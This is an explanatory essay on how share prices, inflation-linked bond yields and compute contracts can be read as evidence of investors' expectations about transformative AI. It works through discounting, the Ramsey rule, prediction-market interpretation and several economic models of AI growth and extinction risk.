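# Market valuations and compute commitments as evidence on expected AI growth

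## The steps from a market price to a belief about AI

Investors who buy shares in artificial intelligence (AI) companies commit money based on what they expect AI to earn in later years, as do AI companies that sign long contracts for computing capacity. Economists and forecasters have tried to infer from these commitments how fast the investors and companies expect AI to grow, and when, if ever, they expect it to transform the economy. The main evidence these economists and forecasters use is share prices, interest rates on government bonds, and *compute commitments*, which are promises to buy or lease computing capacity in future years.

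*Transformative AI* is AI that raises economic growth far above its historical rate or threatens human survival. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, roughly define these outcomes as growth in world output of more than 30% a year, about ten times the usual pace, and human extinction. Both outcomes weaken the reason to save, since savings are worth little to someone who will soon be either very rich or dead. An *AI timeline* is a probability distribution over the date at which transformative AI arrives. A person may hold one, such as a 10% chance by 2030 and an even chance by 2045. It is harder to tell whether market prices reflect one that an outsider can recover.

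### Shares, bonds and present value

A share is part-ownership of a company and entitles the holder to a portion of whatever the company pays out, with no fixed amount or end date. A company's *market value* is its share price times the number of shares, so a company with one billion shares at $100 each has a market value of $100 billion. A bond is a loan that investors can trade, and the borrower owes fixed sums on fixed dates.

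Buyers of either asset pay now for money that comes later, and they pay less the longer they must wait. The *discount rate* is the yearly rate used to convert a future payment into its value today, called its *present value*. Suppose a bond pays $5 after one year and $105 after two. At a discount rate of 5%, its present value is 5/1.05 + 105/1.05², which is $4.76 plus $95.24, or $100. At 10%, the same two payments are worth about $91 because buyers demand more for waiting.

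Someone who knows the bond's payments and sees it trade at $91 can also work backwards to find that buyers are using a rate of about 10%, which is called the bond's *yield*. Subtracting expected inflation from the yield gives the *real interest rate*, so a yield of 5% with expected inflation of 3% means a real rate of roughly 2%.

A share has no final payment, so its price is the sum of an endless series of discounted payments. If the yearly payment D stays constant, that sum is P = D/r, where P is the price and r the discount rate. A share that pays $10 a year is worth $100 at a rate of 10%. An observer who knows a bond's payments can calculate the discount rate from its price, but a share's future payments and discount rate are both unknown, and one price is not enough to determine both.

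### The chain of inference

Suppose that an analyst wants to get from the market value of an imaginary listed AI company, $100 billion, to a date for transformative AI. The argument has to pass through these steps:

1. from the price to the payments that shareholders expect;
2. from those payments to the company's revenue from AI;
3. from that revenue to AI's effect on the whole economy;
4. from the effect on the economy to the date of arrival.

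**Price to payments.** At a discount rate of 10%, investors who value the company at $100 billion expect it to pay $10 billion a year. At 5%, they expect $5 billion. The $10 billion might be an average rather than a steady payment, such as a one-in-ten chance of $100 billion a year and otherwise nothing, though buyers who dislike risk would pay less for that. News about AI can change both the expected payments and the discount rate. In an appendix on share prices, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish point out that the prospect of transformative AI may raise future profits but raise the discount rate by even more. If expected payments double to $20 billion and the rate doubles to 20%, the company is still worth $100 billion, even though investors' expectations have changed.

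Readers who commented on the appendix proposed comparing AI or semiconductor shares with other shares. A general rise in the discount rate affects both groups, so the gap between their prices should be better evidence about AI profits than either price alone. The comparison only partly removes the effect of the discount rate, because a higher rate reduces the value of distant payments most, and an AI company's profits may come much later than a grocer's.

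**Payments to AI revenue.** The $10 billion could be the profit on $20 billion of AI revenue at a 50% margin, or on $100 billion at a 10% margin. It could also come from an older business, such as advertising, with AI adding nothing. Another comment, on the copy of the appendix titled *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, noted that the chipmaker Nvidia's market value is public, but nobody can observe what that value would be if investors expected no AI boom, so there is no baseline to subtract. Revenue can also fail to reach shareholders. Chow and colleagues mention OpenAI's commitment, at the time, to cap its investors' profits, and the possibility that a government would nationalise any company that built transformative AI. An investor who took that possibility seriously could expect enormous revenue and still pay little for the shares.

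**AI revenue to the economy.** World output is about $100 trillion a year, so $20 billion of AI revenue is about 0.02% of it. A company can earn that much by doing existing office work a little more cheaply than people do. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) argues that AI companies may profit from replacing labour at slightly lower cost without any large or lasting effect on growth, so their shares could rise even while investors lower their growth forecasts. Investors could also raise their growth forecasts because they expect a private company to build transformative AI, and the listed company's share price may hardly rise.

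**The economy to a date.** Discounting can give a small income that starts soon the same present value as a larger one that starts later. At a 10% discount rate, $10 billion a year forever, starting next year, is worth $100 billion. Nothing for seven years and then $20 billion a year forever is worth about $103 billion. $13 billion a year for fifteen years, followed by human extinction, is worth about $99 billion. Investors with these three expectations would agree on nearly the same price, even though they disagree about when the income will arrive, how large it will be and whether humanity will survive.

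Inferring beliefs about AI takes fewer steps with government bonds than with shares. A bond's payments do not depend on which company wins or who keeps the profits, so an analyst can go straight from the real interest rate to expectations about the whole economy. On standard theory, that rate rises when people expect faster growth, because they then see less reason to save. This is why Chow and colleagues prefer bonds to shares as a gauge of timelines. However, in Andrews and Farboodi's model, "doom" (extinction) and "bliss" (growth so fast that scarcity ends) affect asset prices in the same way, since in both cases an extra dollar would be worth nothing to its owner. An observer could therefore learn from bonds that investors expect drastic change, but not whether they expect it to be good or bad.

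### What investors believe, and whether they are right

Everything so far concerns what investors believe. Whether their belief is good evidence of what will happen is a separate question. A price may accurately reflect a mistaken opinion, and it may also forecast well even if it is a poor measure of what anyone believes.

The usual reason for trusting prices as forecasts is the *efficient market hypothesis*. In the forum post that preceded their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish state it loosely as the claim that a security's current price incorporates all public information about it, so nobody should expect to make money systematically by trading. Traders who think a share is underpriced buy it to make a profit, which pushes up the price until the share no longer looks underpriced. The price can still be wrong under this hypothesis. Chow and colleagues think it almost certainly is, but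 that nobody knows in which direction.

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) argues that prices pool what many people separately know, and gives the example of tin. When a new use for tin appears or a source of supply fails, the few people who know about it change their orders and the price rises. Users all over the world then use less tin, most of them without learning whether demand rose or supply fell. Hayek saw it as a strength of the system that they don't need to know. But it is a serious limitation for anyone forecasting AI from share prices, because the forecaster is trying to identify the cause, which can't be read from the price alone.

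Chow and colleagues cite two cases in which markets seem to have pooled information well. After the Challenger space shuttle exploded, share prices seem to have pointed to the responsible firm before any definitive information was public. And the economist Armen Alchian used share prices to identify lithium as the material in the hydrogen bomb tests of 1954, after lithium producers' shares had risen 461%. Both cases concern events that had already happened and that some people already understood, which isn't true of the arrival of transformative AI. Chow and colleagues also note that nobody has yet properly tested how well markets forecast over longer horizons.

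The efficient market hypothesis is also hard to test, a point Chow and colleagues credit to the economist Eugene Fama. Showing that a price is wrong requires a model of the right price, and when the two differ, either the market or the model may be wrong. A person with short AI timelines who finds bond yields puzzlingly low faces this ambiguity.

The press release for the Nobel Prize that Fama shared attributes asset prices partly to risk and attitudes to risk, and partly to behavioural biases and to frictions such as borrowing limits, which can stop well-informed investors from correcting a mispricing. Black (1986), in *Noise*, argued that noise, the many small influences on a price, makes markets somewhat inefficient and often prevents anyone from profiting from the inefficiency. According to *Fischer Black was right. Somewhat*, he considered a market efficient if it kept price between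 half of value and twice value, a factor he chose by intuition. By that standard, a company priced at $100 billion might be worth anywhere from $50 billion to $200 billion in an efficient market, and that range could be wider than the differences in valuation implied by most disagreements about AI growth.

### The marginal investor

A market price is closer to the opinion of the *marginal investor*, the buyer or seller whose own valuation equals the current price, than to a poll of all investors. For example, a company might have three shares and five potential investors, who can each afford one share and value it at $150, $120, $100, $60 and $20. The three with the highest valuations will end up owning the shares, and the price cannot go above $100 because the third would drop out. The average valuation is $90. If the top investor becomes convinced that transformative AI is a year away and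 raises his valuation to $1,500, the average rises to $360, but the price stays the same because he already owns the one share he can afford.

A trader with more money can buy more contracts, so the price depends on budgets as well as beliefs. Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, calculated how far the price can differ from the average belief in a simple case. One contract pays $1 if an event happens, and another pays $1 if it does not. Traders have limited budgets and care only about expected winnings, so each spends everything on whichever contract they think is underpriced. Buyers must take equal numbers of the two contracts, so the price p equals the share of all the money held by traders who think the event is more likely than p. At a price of 20 cents, traders whose probability is above 20% hold a fifth of the money, and the price would be the same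 whether they put the probability at 21% or 99%.

At a price of p, the average belief can then lie anywhere between p² and 2p − p². For a price of 50 cents, the range is 25% to 75%. The average is near 25% if half the traders think the event is impossible and half think it is barely more likely than not. It is near 75% if half think the event is barely less likely than not and half think it is certain.

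This result is less damaging than it looks. *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, a reply by Wolfers and Zitzewitz, shows that in a broad class of models the price is usually close to traders' average belief. Manski also notes that under one common form of risk aversion, the price exactly equals the average belief weighted by traders' budgets. Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) objects that Manski had answered a question nobody asked. Advocates of prediction markets say that the price is a good predictor, which it can be without matching traders' average belief. That is a fair defense of using prices to forecast, but Manski's warning still applies to using them to infer what investors *believe* about AI. The price depends on who has money, how much they will risk, and (where only a few of a company's shares are for sale) who was able to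 get any.

### How strong a signal a price is

A price nearly always fits more than one belief, and the *likelihood ratio* measures how much better it fits one than another. It is the probability of seeing the price if investors expect fast AI growth, divided by the probability of seeing it if they do not. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

As an invented example, suppose AI shares would have an 80% chance of being this expensive if investors expected fast growth, and a 40% chance if they expected only a profitable product. The likelihood ratio is 2, so an observer who initially saw a 20% chance that investors expect fast growth (odds of 1 to 4) moves to odds of 1 to 2, or 33%.

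That is a conclusion about investors. To reach one about AI, the observer must also estimate how often investors expect fast growth when it is coming and when it is not. Suppose those rates are 60% and 30%. Then the high price has a probability of 64% if fast growth is coming and 52% if it is not, provided that the future affects today's price only through what investors expect. The likelihood ratio, which was 2 for whether investors expect fast growth, is only about 1.2 for whether it is coming, and an observer who started at 20% on fast growth itself ends at about 24%.

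Before Microsoft's early 2023 investment in OpenAI was official, a commenter on Chow and colleagues' appendix estimated that the deal might in principle add $1 trillion, or about 60%, to Microsoft's market value. Another commenter replied that the estimate counted several years' revenue as annual revenue. When Microsoft announced the deal, its shares rose about 1%, within their normal daily range. Investors may have thought little of OpenAI's prospects, or they may have expected the deal and already priced it in. A 1% rise is about equally likely under either explanation, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the rise should not change anyone's beliefs.

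People who use market evidence on AI often check only one of the two probabilities in the ratio. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) associates low interest rates with a future without transformative AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly human breadth of ability) and high rates with a future with it, and proposes inferring investors' beliefs from the rates. That works if low rates would be unlikely if investors expected transformative AI. Caleb Maresca of New York University disputes this in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In his model, the risk-free interest rate falls to near zero even as growth climbs from 2% to 11%. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on the economic model. If the standard theory is right, the ratio is far below 1 and low rates are strong evidence against short timelines. If Maresca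 is right, low rates fit both beliefs, so the ratio moves towards 1 and the same rates may be almost no evidence.

### Prices and contracts

Anyone who thinks an AI company's shares are too cheap can buy them, and an owner who thinks they are too expensive can sell. These trades can correct the price. A contract for computing capacity, by contrast, reflects one company's decision, on terms it negotiated with the supplier, and an outsider who thinks the buyer is far too optimistic cannot change the amount committed.

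A compute contract may reflect knowledge that no trader has. Hayek emphasized what people know about their own circumstances, much of which never appears in statistics. Executives at an AI company can see how quickly their customers' usage is growing and how well their unreleased models perform, and a large order for capacity may be the first outward sign of either.

The likelihood ratio applies to contracts too, but the rival explanations are different. A company that expects demand to soar will sign for a lot of capacity, but so might one that expects moderate demand and fears that competitors will take the scarce chips first, or one that has negotiated an easy way out. A contract is also evidence mainly about the years it covers, so a lease that runs until 2031 gives some indication of how much capacity the company expects to need until then, but very little about 2040.

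## Theory: how expected AI growth affects share prices and interest rates

Interest rates and share prices are only as good a guide to investors' beliefs about AI as the economic model used to interpret them. The standard model starts with a household deciding how much to spend now and how much to save.

### Why expected growth raises interest rates

A household that saves a dollar this year can spend 1 + r dollars next year, where r is the real interest rate. Impatience discourages saving, because people would rather have the same spending sooner, and ρ (rho) is the yearly rate of impatience. Expected growth also discourages saving, because an extra dollar will be worth less to the household once it is richer. How much less depends on g, the growth rate of its spending, and on θ (theta), which is roughly the percentage by which the value of an extra dollar falls when spending rises by 1%.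 If a household doubles its spending, an extra dollar is worth half as much to it when θ = 1 and a quarter as much when θ = 2.

Households adjust their saving until the interest makes up for both:

r = ρ + θg

Under the Ramsey rule, the real interest rate is r = ρ + θg, where ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, g is expected consumption growth, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value to people as they get richer. If r were lower, people would save less and try to borrow more, which would push the rate back up. Chow and colleagues illustrate the rule with ρ = 1% and θ = 1, so growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

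The rate on a bond depends on growth between now and the bond's final payment. If people were sure that growth would stay at 2% for twenty years and then run at 30% for ten, a 20-year bond would still yield 3%, but a 30-year bond would yield about 12%. So in principle, we could use the yields on bonds of different lengths to estimate when investors expect growth to take off.

### Extinction and survivable disasters

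Extinction risk works like extra impatience. Let δ (delta) be the yearly *hazard*, the probability that humanity dies out in a given year if it has survived until then. To make up for it, savers want about δ more in interest:

r = ρ + δ + θg

An existential risk of 1% a year adds about one percentage point to interest rates. Chow and colleagues found almost no direct evidence on how interest rates respond to existential risk, so they rely on studies of individuals. In one of their two main examples, people in Malawi saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS therapy lengthened lives there. In the other, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but they can't show how interest rates would move in a whole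 economy.

Extinction risk raises r, but the risk of a disaster that people survive and that leaves them poorer lowers it. Suppose θ = 2 and there is a 1% chance that everyone's spending halves next year. If that happened, a saved dollar would be worth four times as much as it is now, so its expected value rises by 3% and r falls by about three percentage points. Anyone using bond yields to judge whether investors fear AI therefore has to specify which kind of disaster they mean.

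### Uncertainty about growth

Ordinary uncertainty lowers r for the same reason. Take a household that spends $100 now and will have either $80 or $120 next year, with equal chances. With θ = 2, an extra dollar would be worth 1.56 times its present value at $80 and 0.69 times at $120. The average is 1.13, so saving is more attractive than it would be if the household were certain of having $100. When growth follows a bell curve, with its average g and variance Var measured in logarithms, the equation becomes:

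r = ρ + θg − ½θ²Var

If θ = 2 and the standard deviation of growth is 2 percentage points, the last term subtracts less than a tenth of a point from r. At a standard deviation of 20 points, it subtracts eight points. If news about AI raises average growth from 2% to 5% but also widens the standard deviation from 2 to 20 points, the extra growth adds six points to r and the extra uncertainty subtracts nearly eight. The real rate then falls by about two points, even though investors expect faster growth.

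Uncertainty about whether transformative AI will arrive also has a large effect on what we can infer from long-term bond yields. With ρ = 1% and θ = 1 as before, a bond that pays one dollar in thirty years is worth 41 cents and yields 3.0% if everyone is sure of 2% growth. If people instead see a 10% chance of 30% annual growth for the whole period, and otherwise still expect 2%, the bond loses about a tenth of its value, falling to 37 cents, and yields 3.4%. This is because people would end up more than 2,000 times richer in the high-growth case, and the dollar would be worth almost nothing to them. A 10% chance of extinction before the payment date would have nearly the same effect. The figure of 31% holds only if everyone is certain of explosive growth. A one-in-ten chance of it might add less than half a percentage point to a 30-year yield, and many other things can move a yield by that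 much.

Uncertainty has a similarly large effect in the model in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026). Wachter and Wachter infer from technology companies' capital spending that long-run growth will average about 7% a year, with a very wide range of possible outcomes. Their parameter for shifting spending between years corresponds to θ = 1, so the real rate would rise by five percentage points if growth were certain to rise from 2% to 7%. With uncertainty included, the real rate rises by only about half a point. The *equity premium*, the extra return investors demand for holding shares instead of safe bonds, rises by about three points.

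### Whose growth sets the rate

The equation treats the economy as one household. Growth raises r only if it makes an extra dollar less valuable to the people who buy bonds, and Chow and colleagues discuss two reasons it might not. If people care only about how their spending compares with their neighbours', growth that lifts everyone equally leaves the value of a dollar unchanged. New goods could also keep that value high, because richer people would always have something new they wanted to buy. The prospect of extinction would still raise r in both cases.

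Inequality is a more serious problem for the standard prediction. In Caleb Maresca's model, households own different assets, and interest rates fall to near zero as growth reaches 11%. Andrews and Farboodi describe the mechanism in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, the July 2026 version of *Pricing Transformative AI*. Good news about AI can shift wealth towards households that own risky assets. The households that set the price of safe bonds then expect to be poorer even as the economy grows faster, so they pay more for those bonds, which lowers yields. In Maresca's model, the equity premium also widens from 6% to over 20%, according to the abstract quoted by Marginal Revolution. Andrews and Farboodi add that AI could lower yields by enriching wealthy people who save a large part of their income, or by improving the government's finances and so making its debt safer.

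Chow and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They argued that asset prices roughly reflect a wealth-weighted average of investors, so the people who get rich would have the most influence on interest rates, and that growth above 30% could not happen without benefits across the economy. The first argument is weaker if the newly rich hold mostly shares and other people set bond prices. The second may be right for 30% growth, but even 11% growth would be extraordinary, and in Maresca's model the gains from it needn't reach the people who buy bonds.

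Inequality can also push rates up. In an earlier model by Maresca (2025), households compete for wealth because it will have strategic value once transformative AI arrives. They accept low returns on productive capital to get it, while interest rates rise well before the technology exists. Maresca's two models therefore predict opposite effects on interest rates, although both include unequal gains from AI. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) report that Chow, Halperin and Mazlish still make the standard prediction in the 2026 version of their paper, and that Federal Reserve policymakers have been debating how AI will affect interest rates.

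### The whole share market

To value shares, the model also needs the payments that shareholders receive. When a payment grows at g a year, growth cancels part of the discounting, and the price is next year's payment divided by r − g. Now imagine a share in the entire economy, whose payments (dividends) D grow at the same rate as everyone's spending. Leaving uncertainty aside, and ignoring the small difference between this year's dividend and next year's, its price is:

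P/D = 1/(r − g) = 1/(ρ + (θ − 1)g)

Growth enters r − g twice, because dividends grow at rate g and the discount rate r includes the term θg. If θ is above one, faster growth raises r by more than it raises g, so the share price falls.

If ρ = 6% and expected growth rises permanently from 2% to 10%, the effect on share prices depends on θ. With θ = 2, the real interest rate rises from 10% to 26% and the price falls from 12.5 times dividends to 6.25 times. With θ = 0.5, the rate rises only from 7% to 11%, and the price rises from 20 times dividends to 100 times. With θ = 1, the effects of faster growth and higher rates cancel, and the price stays at about 16.7 times dividends. The same news could therefore halve share prices or multiply them by five, depending on the value of θ, which economists dispute. The formula also breaks down for very fast growth when θ is low. With θ = 0.5, permanent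 growth of 12% makes the price infinite, so the formula can't be used for permanent growth of 30%.

In *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, an appendix published in 2023, Chow and colleagues call it "simply futile" to extract expectations about AI from share prices. Their main reason is that extinction would wipe out shares, so high prices could at most show hope for safe AI. They add that profits might not reach shareholders, that some companies aren't listed, and that discount rates rise with growth.

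Chow and colleagues mistakenly say that higher growth lowers average share prices if the *elasticity of intertemporal substitution* is greater than one. This elasticity measures how readily people shift spending between years when the interest rate changes. It equals 1/θ in this model, so an elasticity above one means a θ below one, which is the case where growth *raises* prices.

Chow and colleagues repeat the sentence in their November 2023 paper and then contradict it. They cite an estimate from mortgage data that puts the elasticity at 0.1, and correctly say that this would make share prices fall strongly on news of growth. An elasticity of 0.1 means θ = 10, and with ρ = 6% the same rise in growth would cut the price from about 4.2 times dividends to about one. The error doesn't affect their conclusion that the effect on share prices is ambiguous, but it would mislead someone who combined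 the rule with an estimate of the elasticity to interpret high share prices.

The evidence on θ is mixed. Chow and colleagues note that macroeconomists often assume an elasticity below one and finance researchers an elasticity above one. They regress real rates on expected growth and find an implied θ of about 0.5 on average, a value at which growth raises share prices, but they put little weight on the exact figure.

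*Interest Rates and Equity Valuations* (Gormsen and Lazarus, 2026) gives less direct evidence on θ. It splits changes in real rates into those that come from expected growth, from risk and from "pure discounting", which is close to what ρ measures here. Only the pure discounting changes passed one-for-one into share valuations. Changes that came from growth had little effect or the opposite effect. In the simple model, half of a growth-driven rise in r passes through to r − g if θ is 2, none of it does if θ is 1, and r − g falls if θ is below 1. The paper's result therefore fits a θ near or below 1 better than a θ of 2. But it comes from ordinary changes in growth, and people might respond differently to the prospect of becoming many times richer.

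Extinction risk has a clearer effect on share prices. It lowers them, because it adds δ to the discount rate without raising dividends. With growth at 2%, a 1% hazard lowers the price from 12.5 times dividends to 11.1 if θ = 2, and from 20 to 16.7 if θ = 0.5. The effect of uncertainty about growth is again ambiguous. Uncertainty lowers r, which raises share prices, but it also makes shares riskier, which raises the equity premium and lowers prices. If the average level of future income stays the same, the net effect is to raise share prices when θ is above one and lower them when it is below one.

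### AI companies and the rest of the market

AI companies earn only part of the economy's profits, and AI could make that part larger. Suppose θ = 2 and faster growth halves the price of the market relative to its dividends. AI shares then hold their value only if AI companies immediately double their share of all dividends. If the gain comes ten years later, their share has to rise five- or sixfold, because at a 26% discount rate dividends after the first decade are worth much less today. Even investors who were sure of an AI boom could therefore value AI shares less if they expected the boom to make everyone richer and the profits to come late.

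Competition, taxes and government seizure limit how much of the gain shareholders can keep. Several companies with similar systems may cut their prices until most of the benefit goes to customers. If investors expect the AI companies' share of dividends to double, but see an even chance that governments will seize the companies before that happens, the expected share stays the same. Chow and colleagues also mention a "Windfall Clause", a company's promise to give away profits above some threshold.

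AI shares could be expensive even if investors don't expect AI to make them better off. Someone who fears losing their income to AI could buy AI shares as insurance, since the shares would gain value in the scenario where their wages fell.

### The insurance value of AI shares

*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) models this motive. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, designed the model and had AI agents write everything after the preface. Chen warns in the preface that a proposition about when households would try to block AI development is incorrect as written. The pricing results below do not depend on that proposition.

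In Chen's model, a typical household sets the prices of listed shares. A separate group, the AI owners, holds private AI capital such as founders' stakes. A *singularity*, a sudden and dramatic improvement in AI, occurs each year with probability p. It causes extinction with probability ξ (xi). Otherwise, total consumption rises by 50% but the household's share of it halves, so the household's consumption falls by 25% (1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75).

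Listed AI companies initially pay 15% of all dividends. The singularity raises their share to 32% and total dividends by half, so AI dividends become 3.2 times as large and other companies' dividends 1.2 times as large. The singularity also cuts the household's consumption by a quarter. With a θ of 4, the household then values an extra dollar 3.16 times as much as before, so AI shares pay out most when it most needs the money.

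The price of a share relative to its dividend is then A/(1 − A), where

A = β(1 + g)^(1−θ) × [(1 − p) + p(1 − ξ)mG]

Here β, the weight the household puts on next year relative to this one, is 0.96, and normal growth g is 2%. The value of an extra dollar after the singularity, m, is 3.16, and G is the jump in that company's dividends. With no chance of a singularity, A is about 0.905 and every share costs about 9.5 times its dividend. With p = 1% and no extinction risk, non-AI shares rise to 13.3 times dividends. For AI shares, the formula is a poor approximation. It gives a ratio of about 76 because it assumes that the ratio stays the same after a singularity, even though AI then has less of the economy left to take over. Chen's exact calculation gives 26.5, about twice the ratio for other shares.

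The premium depends on *incomplete markets*, meaning that people can't buy insurance against some of the things they fear. The household can buy listed AI shares, but it can't buy founders' stakes, shares in unlisted companies, or companies that don't exist yet. If it could, it would gain from the singularity along with the AI owners. Its consumption would rise by half, and an extra dollar would be worth only about a fifth as much to it as before. With that value, the formula gives prices of about 9.1 times dividends for AI shares and 8.8 for the others, so nearly all of the premium disappears.

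Extinction risk lowers AI valuations because shares can't insure anyone against it. At p = 1%, if a fifth of singularities end in extinction, the price of AI shares falls from 26.5 to 20.5 times dividends, and the price of other shares from 13.3 to 12.0. AI shares lose more because more of their value depends on the household surviving the singularity.

The household's fear would also lower interest rates. Chen does not price bonds, but applying the household's preferences to a one-year safe bond gives a real interest rate about 2.4 percentage points lower with a 1% chance of a singularity than with none (again without extinction). As in Maresca's 2026 model, expected growth can rise for the economy as a whole while the people buying bonds prepare to be poorer.

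Chen's model fixes how much the singularity hurts the household, regardless of how many AI shares the household already owns. In practice, workers whose pensions hold many AI shares would have less reason to buy more, which would shrink the premium. The evidence for the premium is also thin. Chen points out that the technology-heavy NASDAQ index has gained roughly 50% more than the broader S&P 500 since 2015, but concedes that part of the gap reflects faster earnings growth and that the two indexes overlap. Still, if investors do buy AI shares as insurance, an analyst who treats the whole price as a forecast of profits will overestimate the growth that investors expect.

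### What each belief predicts

The table shows how each belief discussed above affects prices today, with everything else unchanged. It treats fast growth that most investors share in separately from the kind that Chen models.

| If investors come to expect | Real interest rates | Whole share market | AI shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, safe growth that benefits most people | Rise | Falls if θ is above one, rises if it is below one | Beat the market if AI companies' share of profits grows enough to offset later payment, but may still fall |
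| A higher risk of extinction | Rise | Falls | Fall, and lose some of their insurance value |
| More uncertainty about growth | Fall | Could go either way, as r falls but the equity premium rises | Could go either way, and rise if they pay most when investors are poor |
| Fast growth that makes most investors poorer | Fall | Rises in Chen's model | Rise most in Chen's model |
| No change | No change | No change | No change |

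## Bond yields: their level and their response to AI model releases

Several governments sell bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices. The yield on such a bond is a real interest rate, so nobody has to estimate expected inflation. Some of these bonds run for 30 or 50 years. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used these yields to argue that markets did not expect transformative AI soon.

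### The argument from low long-term rates

In autumn 2021 Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%. The 30-year real yield in the United States began 2022 below zero and ended the year at 1.6%. Under the standard theory (r = ρ + θg, plus any extinction risk), investors who expected explosive growth or extinction before these bonds matured would have demanded far higher yields. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI is probably decades away or bond markets are badly wrong about it.

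To judge how high rates should be, they built a model in which transformative AI has some chance of arriving each year. If it arrives, there is a 15% chance of extinction and an 85% chance that growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year. With no chance of transformative AI, the model gives a 30-year real rate of 2.8%. The table shows how much different timelines add to that rate.

| Chance of transformative AI | Addition to the 30-year real rate (percentage points) |
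|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

The 45% row follows forecasts by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. In that row, raising the chance of extinction from 0% to 100% moves the predicted rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%, because a saved dollar is nearly worthless to its owner in either outcome.

If the model is right, the bottom two rows are very hard to reconcile with the bond market, because real rates in the historical data that Chow and colleagues use never exceeded 5%. The top two rows are easier to reconcile with it. The model's 2.8% was 1.2 points above the actual yield, so its error is larger than the whole effect of a 20% chance by 2043. The actual yield also rose by about two points during 2022, which Chow and colleagues attribute mostly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. Yields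 could therefore have looked much as they did even if investors had given transformative AI a 20% chance within twenty years.

### Whether rates have followed growth

The argument also depends on real rates responding to expected growth in practice. Chow and colleagues compared yields on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with economic growth over the following ten years and found that higher yields tended to precede faster growth. Their fitted line predicts average growth of 2.6% a year over the next decade when the US yield is 1.6%.

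They warn against taking that figure seriously. Britain's record, the longest of the four, begins in 1985, so it contains only three full, non-overlapping decades. They found a similar pattern in ordinary bond yields from 39 countries since 1954, but those yields and the growth figures both include inflation, which could produce much of the pattern by itself.

The academic paper that grew out of the post adds evidence on what people *expected*, which is closer to the theory's subject. Chow and colleagues combine inflation-linked bonds with surveys of expected inflation in many countries. Andrews and Farboodi report that in the June 2026 version, medium-term real rates rise with both forecast growth and the growth that followed. Earlier studies mostly found a weak or negative relationship, but they used short-term rates or cruder measures of inflation. The new evidence makes the standard theory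 more credible for ordinary differences in growth of a few points. Applying it to growth of 30% is still a large extrapolation. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) also objects that "economic growth" is not one thing, so faster growth need not raise rates.

### Other influences on yields

Long-term Treasury yields averaged around 4.25% in 2023 and 2024, according to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026). That figure includes expected inflation, so the real yield was lower, and well below the 5.9% that Cotra's timelines imply in the model. In an interview recorded in March 2026, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not shown up in interest rates.

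Even a large rise in yields would need careful reading, since many things move them besides AI:

- **Deficits.** A government that borrows more has to attract more lenders, and they may ask for extra yield if they worry about default.
- **Inflation risk.** Buyers of ordinary bonds want compensation for the chance that inflation turns out higher than they expect.
- **Demand for safe assets.** Ageing populations and longer retirements can increase saving, and nervous investors move into government bonds. Both push yields down.
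- **Ease of trading.** Inflation-linked bonds are harder to sell quickly than ordinary ones, so their yields are an imperfect measure of the real rate.

AI itself may work through some of these. PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* argues that over the next several years AI could increase demand for safe assets and reduce the extra yield that investors want for holding long bonds, even if it eventually speeds up growth. (PIMCO is a large manager of bond funds, so this is a convenient conclusion for it.)

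Chow and colleagues reply that growth of 30% would swamp factors like ageing, but that holds only if investors are fairly confident of it.

### Whether an investor can profit from short timelines

If bond markets are wrong about AI, someone should be able to profit from the mistake. Chow and colleagues suggest *shorting* long-term government bonds, which means borrowing them, selling them, and buying them back later at a lower price. They estimate that a three-percentage-point rise in long-term rates would reduce the value of US government bonds by at least $1 trillion. By their rule of thumb, a fund of long-term inflation-linked bonds would lose 60%. The rule overstates losses when rates change a lot, and the exact loss on a single payment due in twenty years is about 44%, but a short seller would still make a very large profit.

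Critics object that this bet pays out when money no longer matters, because AI has either killed everyone or made everyone so rich that the winnings add little. If they are right, an investor with short timelines would have no reason to make the trade, and low yields would not show that such investors are rare.

The reply is that the bettor does not have to wait for transformative AI. Bond prices fall when other investors start to expect it, which could happen years earlier, while money is still useful. The bet fails only if AI takes over before investors can react. Chow and colleagues think few people should be confident of that, because the takeover would have to happen almost overnight and investors would have to notice nothing beforehand.

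This answers the objection logically, but the profit depends on when other people change their minds. Suppose someone expects transformative AI in ten years. They would have seven years to enjoy the money if the rest of the market were convinced in year three, but only one if that took until year nine, after nine years of paying interest on borrowed bonds and risking a forced exit if yields fell. Commenters on the post raised versions of this problem. One suggested that large institutions might buy whatever the early sceptics sold, which would keep yields low for years. Another pointed out that nobody at the trading firm Jane Street makes multi-year bets on interest rates with the firm's money, so a trader there who wanted to would have to leave and raise hundreds of millions of dollars elsewhere.

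So the objection weakens the claim that speculators would have corrected any mistake, but it has much less effect on the other half of the argument, which is about ordinary saving. If a large part of the public expected to be rich or dead within a decade, many of them would save less, and rates would rise even if no one speculated on them. Low yields are therefore decent evidence that most savers are not acting on short timelines.

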